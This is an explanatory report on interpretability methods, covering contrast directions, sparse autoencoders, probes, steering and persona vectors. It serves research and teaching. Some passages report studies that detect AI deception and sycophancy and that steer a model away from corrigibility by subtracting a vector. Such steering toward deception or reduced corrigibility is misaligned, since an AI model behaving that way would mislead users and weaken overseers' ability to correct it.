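# Identifying learned concepts in neural networks by contrast directions and feature dictionaries

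## What it means for part of a network to represent a concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it uses automatically, so nobody knows in advance what any of them is for. Interpretability research tries to find out afterwards. A typical finding is that some quantity inside a network represents a concept such as French text, gender or deception.

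Researchers use two main methods to find how a network represents a concept. In the first, they run the network on inputs with and without the concept, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. In the second, they train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into a long list of components, then look for a component that corresponds to the concept. Both methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations.

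### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. Each position in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input (Işık, 2026, Stanford slides), and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation from the residual stream therefore holds what all the earlier layers have accumulated, whereas the output of one attention or perceptron part holds only that part's contribution (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*).

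A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called activation space. A direction in this space is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation and a direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Because the direction has length 1, the dot product equals the length of the activation's projection onto it, with a minus sign if the projection points the opposite way.

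Take an imaginary network with two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sentence A | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| French sentence B | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| English sentence | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

For sentence A, the sum is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Neither neuron alone separates the languages, because in both columns the English value lies between the two French ones. The projection does separate them, so it is a candidate measure of "French".

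Researchers can use the same arithmetic to change an activation. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from sentence A's activation leaves (4, −3), whose projection is 0. They can then let the network continue from this activation to see what it does without that component. Adding (3, 4) to the English sentence's activation gives (3, 6), whose projection is 6.6. Adding a vector to an activation while the network runs is called steering.

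### What does the representing, and what it represents

Papers in this field often use "feature" both for a direction and for the property it corresponds to. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks consist of features connected by weights, which puts features inside the network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, features are mostly things outside the network, like the colour red or a dog's snout. Philosophers of mind call the thing inside a system that does the representing the "vehicle", and the thing outside that it represents the "content". On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

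The distinction separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which part of it carries that content. It also shows how easily the content can be misidentified. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what would make a vehicle represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. Similarly, the direction in the example above could carry "French", "a Romance language", "anything other than English" or "text with accented letters", and directions for all four would give about the same projections on a test set of French and English sentences. Williams and colleagues also set a condition that much machine-learning usage drops, which is that a vehicle must have the function of encoding its content so as to drive suitable behaviour, so a pattern that merely correlates with French does not qualify.

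This report distinguishes between concepts, features and latents. A concept is a property of the world or the text that people can name. A feature is a property that the network represents and uses, whether or not any method has found it. A latent is one entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. It consists of a direction and a rule for how strongly the latent responds to an input, and it "fires" when that response is above zero.

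Other papers use the word "feature" more loosely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function from texts to numbers, independent of any network, which makes it a concept in this section's terms. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature" for the dictionary's directions, which belong to latents.

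Concepts and features need not correspond. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a variable that counts the iterations of a loop in an internal procedure. A network could well represent this variable with a direction, but the variable corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and someone looking only at the texts on which the direction was active would struggle to interpret it.

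### The linear representation hypothesis

The example had one direction for one concept. The linear representation hypothesis covers all of a network's features at once: an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature on the present input. In symbols,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where x is the activation, a₁ is the direction of the first feature, z₁ is its strength, and so on for m features.

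The idea goes back to word embeddings, older models that gave each word a single vector. In these models, king − man + woman was close to queen, but such patterns were inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on the analogy tests of its day and below 30% on a larger test.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), split linearity into two properties. Composition as addition means that features combine by adding their vectors, so a French text about dogs gets the French vector plus the dog vector. Intensity as scaling means that more of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction, so a page entirely in French would lie further along the French direction than a page with a few French phrases. Olah separated both from the idea that every feature has just one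 dimension, which the 2022 report had included in its definition. He drew this distinction in response to Engels and colleagues (2024), who found features that fill a small subspace instead of a line. He argued that most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but that researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling fail.

A sum of concept vectors also omits how the concepts relate. The vectors for "dog", "man" and "bites" add up to the same activation whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog, so a network that distinguishes the two cases must use more than these three vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), call the plain sum a "bag of features" and point out that most computer programs need richer data structures than a bag.

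### Superposition

The formula allows more features than neurons. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so the direction of any further feature has to overlap with some of the others. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Overlap causes interference, because a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place three features on a plane at 120° to one another, so that the dot product of any two directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the three projections are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as networks routinely do, gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel,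 and the activation is the same as if none were present. So superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur on any one input.

How many features a network can represent depends on how it reads them out. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are present at once, about k² log m neurons are enough for a dot product to recover each feature's strength to within a fixed error, and that no linear readout can work with many fewer. Non-linear methods can recover the features from only about k log(m/k) neurons. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons for a fixed k, but the number of neurons needed grows much faster with k when the network uses dot products.

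Garg and colleagues also show that the best vector for measuring a feature can differ from the vector that the feature adds. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto cat's direction gives 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2, because that vector is perpendicular to happy's. The phrase "the French direction" may therefore refer to either the vector that the French feature adds or the vector that best measures it.

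Superposition is a large part of why researchers turned from neurons to directions. They had found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which has to happen when there are more features than neurons. (Some researchers have since argued that neurons are more readable than this account suggests.) Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron then responds to both features. As Shi and colleagues note, the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. In both cases, individual neurons are the wrong axes for finding features, which is reason enough to search for other directions.

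### The weak and the strong form

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the hypothesis the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the hypothesis still has no agreed wording. The differences between the wordings matter.

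Smith distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses each have their own direction, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. He considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because examples of linear features, however many, do not show what the remaining features are like. Later experiments have found features that do not fit a single direction. Smith also notes that the hypothesis is often combined with an unstated assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If that assumption and the strong form were both true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network. Some safety proposals, such as listing every feature and checking whether it is safe, need something close to a complete description.

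Olah and Smith interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic had trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on one of its Claude models. Olah counted 13 million features in it, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Smith thinks this follows only if the strong form is true. A network might play legal chess using a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no single part that represents how a knight moves, and knowledge of coffee shops could work the same way.

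Lee and colleagues have a different objection to the weak form. They argue that it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any non-linear feature someone finds was not one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the network, the location in it, the feature and the data. The feature then has a linear representation if a linear function of the activation predicts it on those data with an average error below a stated tolerance.

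A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. From the first result alone, the researchers might have concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly, when they had just tested for the wrong feature.

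### Four claims about one concept

Suppose a researcher reports a latent for French. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, distinguish four claims that such a report may make: that a description of the latent predicts when it fires, that the method has recovered a feature of the network, that the network uses this feature in its own computation, and that the latent is useful for some task. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Research on how language models handle the language of a text has produced evidence on each claim.

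To describe the latents, Deng and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B (a small Google model) and two larger models. They scored each latent by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. Latent 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B activated strongly on Chinese and weakly on the other languages, so "Chinese" is a fair first description. "Chinese characters" fits almost as well, since most of the other nine languages use different scripts. Deciding between them would require further tests, for example with Chinese text in Latin letters.

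Another of their experiments did narrow down a description. A latent for Spanish barely responded to a French or Korean noun on its own, but responded more when the noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence. This result fits the description "Spanish context" better than "Spanish words", which would not predict the difference.

It is much harder to establish that the dictionary has recovered a feature of the network. Deng and colleagues found that, in some layers, removing the top two French latents together damaged the model's predictions of French text more than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In six layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. Perhaps the network has one French feature that the dictionary has split in two, or perhaps it has a French feature and another shared by several related languages. Researchers can check the answer in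 a toy network because they put the features in themselves, but they have no such list for a language model, and a good description does not provide one.

A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information a latent picks up, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Removing the latent's direction is a better test. When Deng and colleagues did this for each language's top two latents, predictions got much worse for that language and changed far less for the others. This is good evidence that the directions affect the output, but it does not prove that the model ordinarily works through them. As Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, an artificial change can act through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. Removal can also make a feature that the network does use seem dispensable, because another part of the network does the same job.

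Whether a representation is useful depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that latents can identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for this, and they could do so even if the network never used them. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two projects with opposite aims. LangSAE removes language information from a search system's vectors so that a query can find relevant documents in any language. CLaS-Bench tests ways of making a model answer in a chosen language, where the user wants to strengthen that information. On that benchmark, a vector made by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same subtraction on a sparse autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, 20 and 25, so the gap does not show that the dictionary caused the lower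 score.

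## How a contrast direction is computed

A contrast direction is computed from two sets of inputs, a positive set that has the concept and a negative set that lacks it. The direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations. This is easy to calculate, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which inputs to use and where in the network to measure the activations.

### Choosing inputs, a token and a layer

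The two sets should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, because any other consistent difference between them also ends up in the direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such sets for three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their deception pairs differ only in the system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message), which describes the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other. In both cases, the assistant starts to state the same true fact. In the pairs for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the user makes the same false claim and only the reply differs. The non-sycophantic set also includes replies that agree with a user who is right, so that a direction for agreement in general would separate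 the sets poorly.

Each token has its own activation at each layer, so the researcher also has to pick a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to pick the token for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They ran Llama 2 models on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then reran the Chicago sentence many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" to "true". Replacing activations over the city's name had a large effect, presumably because they carry the name. Replacing those over the last word and the full stop also had a large effect, and these tokens come late enough in the sentence that their activations could carry its truth value. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations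 over the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself.

Other researchers average over many tokens. This works when the evidence for a concept is spread through a text, as with Bajwa and Poesio's third behaviour, recognising that a conversation has high stakes. Averaging works badly when one word carries the evidence, as in their sycophancy data, where the templated sycophantic and honest replies differed mostly in the final word. The last token alone gave better detection there, because averaging mixed it with many uninformative tokens.

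Researchers usually choose a layer by trying all of them and keeping the best, but the best layer for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio detected deception, high stakes and sycophancy best at layers 12, 20 and 19 of 32, respectively. Steering was most effective at layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that the effect of steering Llama 2 7B dropped steeply from about layer 17 of 32. They suggest that by that layer the model may already have used the information they were trying to change.

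### Subtracting the means

With the activations recorded, let μ⁺ be the average over the positive set and μ⁻ the average over the negative set. The difference in means is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the inputs come in pairs, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector. Pairing still helps because it balances the sets, so whatever both members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of personality traits, used 200 pairs of sentences per trait, each pair written to match in length, topic and sentence structure.

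Dividing d by its length gives a direction, d̂ = d/‖d‖. To measure the concept in a new activation x, researchers compute the projection x·d̂. For a yes-or-no answer, they can set a threshold halfway between the average projections of the two sets. To steer the model toward the concept, they replace x with x + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers the model away from the concept.

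A longer vector has a larger effect at the same α, so comparing methods by α alone can be misleading. Marks and Tegmark scale each vector so that adding it once to the average false statement raises the probe's output to that of the average true statement. Bajwa and Poesio do the same for their behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the model's text worse, which limits how large α can be in practice.

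### Two alternatives to the difference in means

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. To apply it to a contrast, researchers first compute the difference within each pair, δᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻. The first principal component is then the unit vector v that maximises

(v·δ₁)² + (v·δ₂)² + … + (v·δₙ)²

Standard software subtracts the average from the vectors before doing this, which here would remove the mean difference the researcher is looking for. Randomly swapping the order within half of the pairs avoids the problem, because the differences then already average to about zero. The method does not determine the sign of v, so the researcher needs the labels to decide which end is positive.

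The other alternative is a linear probe, usually logistic regression. The probe estimates the probability that an activation x came from the positive set as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to bring p close to 1 on the positive set and close to 0 on the negative set. The contrast direction is the direction of w, which is perpendicular to the boundary where p = ½. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference in means depends only on the two averages. The vector w also depends on how the activations spread around those averages.

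An activation often has more entries than there are training examples, so many different vectors separate the training set perfectly. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the length of w. When the two sets are the same size, a stronger penalty brings the direction of w closer to the difference in means, d. With plenty of data and no penalty, the two directions can be quite different. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both sets have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, then w points along Σ⁻¹d. Σ measures how much each neuron varies within a set and how much the neurons vary together. Multiplying d by the inverse of Σ is a statistical method called linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936.

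### An example where the methods disagree

Suppose that an imaginary network has two neurons and that its activations average (1, 0) on French texts and (0, 0) on English ones. The difference in means is d = (1, 0). Within each language, both neurons have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, perhaps because both also respond to how formal a text is:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The inverse of this matrix is [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]], so the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹d = (2.78, −2.22). This direction is about 39° from the difference in means.

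The classifier uses neuron 2, even though its average is the same in both languages, because neuron 2 shows how formal the text is, and formality also shifts neuron 1 within each language. The classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), so it subtracts 0.8 times neuron 2 from neuron 1. This keeps the gap between the two languages' averages at 1 but reduces the variance within each language from 1 to 0.36.

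The first principal component goes wrong in the opposite direction. If each French text is paired with an unrelated English one, the differences within pairs have mean (1, 0) and covariance 2Σ. The variation due to formality then pulls the component towards itself, to about (0.81, 0.59). With bell-shaped distributions and a threshold halfway between the averages, the three directions perform as follows:

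| Method | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
| Linear classifier | (0.78, −0.62) | −39° | 80% |
| First principal component, unmatched pairs | (0.81, 0.59) | +36° | 62% |

More closely matched pairs would mostly correct the principal component. If the two texts in each pair shared 90% of the variation unrelated to language, the component's angle would shrink to about 9°. The difference in means would still be (1, 0).

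The classifier's advantage depends on the correlation between the neurons. If the covariance were −0.8 in a new collection of texts, the same classifier would get only about 62% right, while the difference in means would still get 69%. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected direction only on test data of the same kind as the training data, and the difference in means on other data.

An angle such as 39° can also be a poor guide to how differently two directions behave. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for truth in activations with 8,192 entries, where the data effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions. An ordinary angle also counts the other dimensions, which have almost no effect on a probe's readings. The paper therefore weights the comparison by the covariance of the test data, which amounts to measuring the correlation between the two probes'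 readings. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of text worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In the French example, the first two directions have a cosine of 0.78, and the correlation between their readings is about 0.70.

### Why reading and writing can need different directions

A good direction for reading a concept ignores everything else in the activation, while a good direction for writing it makes the change that the concept itself would make. In the small example from Garg and colleagues in Section 1, the best vector for measuring "cat" differed from the vector that "cat" adds.

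In the French example, steering with the classifier's direction, scaled in Marks and Tegmark's way, means adding about (0.61, −0.49). This raises the classifier's output exactly as much as adding (1, 0) would. But it moves neuron 1 only 61% of the way from English to French, and it changes neuron 2 by −0.49, although French does not affect that neuron. If later layers detect French from neuron 1, the steering will be too weak, and any layer that uses neuron 2 for something else will receive a false signal. The difference in means avoids both problems, provided that language is the only thing that differs on average between the two sets.

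Experiments partly support this. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from statements about cities and used them to make Llama 2 13B treat false Spanish–English translations as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false translations true as confidently as it did the true ones. The difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. With the larger Llama 2 70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Marks and Tegmark also made the 70B model treat true translations as false, and in that test logistic regression scored higher for three of the five training sets.

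In the same experiments, Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-in-means direction between likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth. This direction was unreliable for classifying statements as true or false, but scored 0.70 when used to make the 13B model accept false translations. Likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in that test set, so the direction may have worked through likelihood. A direction may therefore steer a model towards a concept without representing that concept.

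Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the pattern extends to other behaviours. They measured reading by the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On real conversations with high or low stakes, logistic regression reached 0.774 and the difference in means 0.737. To measure steering, they asked the model whether a low-stakes conversation had high stakes and recorded how far steering moved its answer, where 1 is again the full gap between the classes. At double strength, the difference in means moved the answer by 1.34 and logistic regression by 0.32. For deception, too, logistic regression was better at reading and the difference in means was better at steering.

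For sycophancy the results were reversed. The difference in means at the last token was best for reading, and a logistic probe that had learned which tokens to weight was best for steering. But for steering, Bajwa and Poesio computed the difference in means over whole replies instead of at the last token, and this diluted the one informative word. So the reversal may have come more from the choice of tokens than from the formula.

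Their steering results also depend on what is measured. The large shifts above were in how the model judged a conversation someone else had written. When the steered model wrote its own reply to the real conversations, a judge model's rating of how strongly the reply showed high-stakes awareness rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the model's answer with parts that do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B into latents from a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 latents most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

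### From word vectors to representation engineering

Researchers working with word embeddings had already treated the difference between two vectors as meaningful, as in king − man + woman. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the internal activations of image classifiers. A user collects photos of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to tell apart the activations the two sets produce. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector", v.

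Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept matters to a decision, for example whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. Let h be the network's score for "zebra", written as a function of the activation x. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the rate at which h changes for a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(x)·v

S was computed for many zebra photos, and the reported measure is the fraction for which it was positive. A value near 1 means that moving towards stripes raised the zebra score for almost every photo, and a value near 0 means that it lowered the score for almost every photo. The measure ignores the size of the change, so it can be 1 even if the effect on each photo is very small.

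This method uses a direction trained to detect a concept to estimate how that concept affects the network's output, and the French example shows the risk. Suppose the gradient of a network's score is (0, 1), so the score rises with neuron 2 and doesn't depend on neuron 1. The gradient's dot product with the classifier's direction is −0.62, so French would seem to lower the score. Its dot product with the difference in means is 0, which is correct for this network.

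Any two sets of photos produce a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photos each time, and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that instead compares the scores with those from vectors trained to separate one random set from another. The scores from these vectors are often very close to 0.5.

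Later work found the test too lenient. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false-positive rate of 100% for the t-test in its experiments, because the test underestimated how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. It proposes shuffling the labels of the examples, computing a vector from each shuffled set, and measuring how often these vectors do as well as the real one. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the choice of random photos can also introduce error by shifting the scores from run to run. *α-TCAV* (2026) models this variation by treating the concept vector as a random variable.

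In 2023, several groups began using such vectors to control language models. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, summarizes the main methods. Activation addition, by Turner and colleagues, takes the difference between the activations for two prompts and adds it to the model's activations as it generates text. Representation engineering, by Zou and colleagues, takes the first principal component of the differences between many pairs and uses it both to detect a concept and to control it. Inference-time intervention, by Li and colleagues, trains a probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention component) to find the heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then steers those heads along the difference between their mean activations for true and false answers. Li and colleagues also tried steering with the probes'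 directions and got worse results. Bajwa and Poesio regard this as the earliest sign that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for controlling it.

Panickssery and colleagues thought that a single pair of prompts gave too noisy a vector, so their method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. They record the activation at that letter. To steer the model, they add the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to be corrected or changed, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to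 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

### Persona vectors

All these methods need someone to write or collect the contrasting inputs. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this step for personality traits. The user supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The procedure returns a direction, which Chen and colleagues call a persona vector.

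*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the procedure and describes its steps. Given a description of the trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and instructions for scoring the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers use half of the questions to compute the vector and the other half to test it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt while the researchers record its activations. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for the trait-suppressing answers from the average for the trait-expressing ones to get a vector. They then keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.

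The procedure also has to handle cases where the model does not follow the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For empathy, the researchers instruct the model in one system prompt to be compassionate and listen carefully, and in the opposite prompt to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings. They then ask it questions such as how it would support a friend who has just lost their job. Ten prompts and 40 questions give 400 answers, which GPT-4.1-mini scores for empathy. The researchers keep answers to the positive prompts only if they score above 50, and answers to the negative prompts only if they score below 50. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers in each group, and take the difference between the two group averages. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires answers to be coherent, and compares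 averaging over the answer's tokens with averaging over the prompt's tokens and with using only the prompt's last token.

Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both ends of five personality dimensions. They steered a model with each vector while it answered the held-out questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the trait from 0 to 100:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
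| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Each of the first two vectors gave wide control over its trait. The model was already so dependable that there was little room to increase dependability. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak result for self-interest to safety training, which would suppress the trait, though a poor vector could also explain it. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed in partly similar directions, so they were not fully independent.

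*Neural Transparency* instead tested persona vectors for reading traits from activations. For each trait, a language model wrote 25 system prompts meant to express it at five levels of intensity, and the researchers projected the activation at the end of each prompt onto the persona vector. The intended level explained 73–90% of the variation in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making up facts). These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest average on this measure. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave more extreme projections even when the meaning was the same, so the projections partly reflected prompt length.

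Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar procedure to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, in three open models. They used two methods to compute a direction for how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. One took the difference between the average activation in that role and the average over the characters. The other took the first principal component of the character vectors, without labels for which characters resembled an assistant. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71, and both worked about equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means for other models, because the largest variation among characters may not always concern the assistant.

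## What a contrast direction leaves undetermined

The difference in means is a fixed calculation, so two researchers who use the same inputs, token and layer get the same vector. But the calculation uses only the two sets of inputs, not the concept the researchers had in mind. The vector may therefore stand for something broader or narrower than that concept, or for something different.

### The choice of negative set

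Suppose a network has one feature for "animal" and one for "feline", each with its own coordinate. A cat's activation is then (1, 1), a dog's (1, 0) and a car's (0, 0). A researcher who wants a direction for "cat" has to subtract something from the cats, and the result depends on what:

| Negative set | Cats minus negatives | Dot product with cat | With dog | With car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
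| Cars | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Half dogs, half cars | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With dogs as the negative set, "animal" cancels because cats and dogs share it, and the vector measures only "feline". With cars as the negative set, the vector also includes "animal", so a dog scores halfway between a car and a cat. All three vectors separate cats from everything else in the example, so they would score equally on an accuracy test, but they have different effects in steering. Adding (1, 1) to the car's activation turns it into the cat's. Adding (0, 1) gives a feline that is not an animal. No input in the example produces that activation, so it is hard to predict what later layers would do with it.

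Kim and colleagues use this dependence to compare related concepts. Vectors for brown hair and black hair, each computed against random photos, tend to be far from perpendicular, presumably because both contain what the two kinds of hair have in common. The researchers therefore train the classifier on one concept against the other. For stripes, they use dotted and meshed textures as the negative set. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) names each vector by both sets, as the relative vector from the negative concept to the positive one.

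A vector computed against random photos also depends on the collection they come from, because it measures how the concept differs from the average photo in that collection. Street scenes would give a different vector from wildlife. Similarly, the empathy vector in Section 2 runs from dismissive answers to compassionate ones, and a vector that started from ordinary answers could point in a different direction.

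### Confounded contrasts

The same arithmetic lets in properties that nobody meant to include. If activations are sums of feature vectors, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, then

d = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + … + Δₘaₘ

where a₁ is the direction of the first feature and Δ₁ is its average strength in the positive set minus its average strength in the negative set. Every feature whose average differs between the sets enters the vector, in proportion to the difference.

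Suppose that 80% of the French texts in a collection are formal, but only 30% of the English ones. If formality has strength 1 in formal texts and 0 in the rest, d is the French vector plus half the formality vector. Steering with d would make a text both more French and more formal. Collecting more texts of the same kind would reduce random error but would not remove the formality component from d. Random error can be large in small samples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from 5–30 activations varied so widely that any real differences between types of prompt could not be detected.

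*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that sets of prompts often differ by accident in ways such as length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where an age direction built from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man" also changes people's gender. Kim and colleagues ranked photos of stripes by a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, possibly because of the suits in photos of CEOs.

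Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much a probe relies on such correlates. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they then collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with these images as the positive examples. On new images, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the original probes were right 81% of the time on average. The second probes were right 74% of the time, although none of their training images contained the object. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

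Part of that similarity comes from the design, because the first probe selected the second's training images and the second could therefore score well by reproducing the first's outputs. The experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the object itself, but it can't tell us what share of the first probe's accuracy comes from correlates.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

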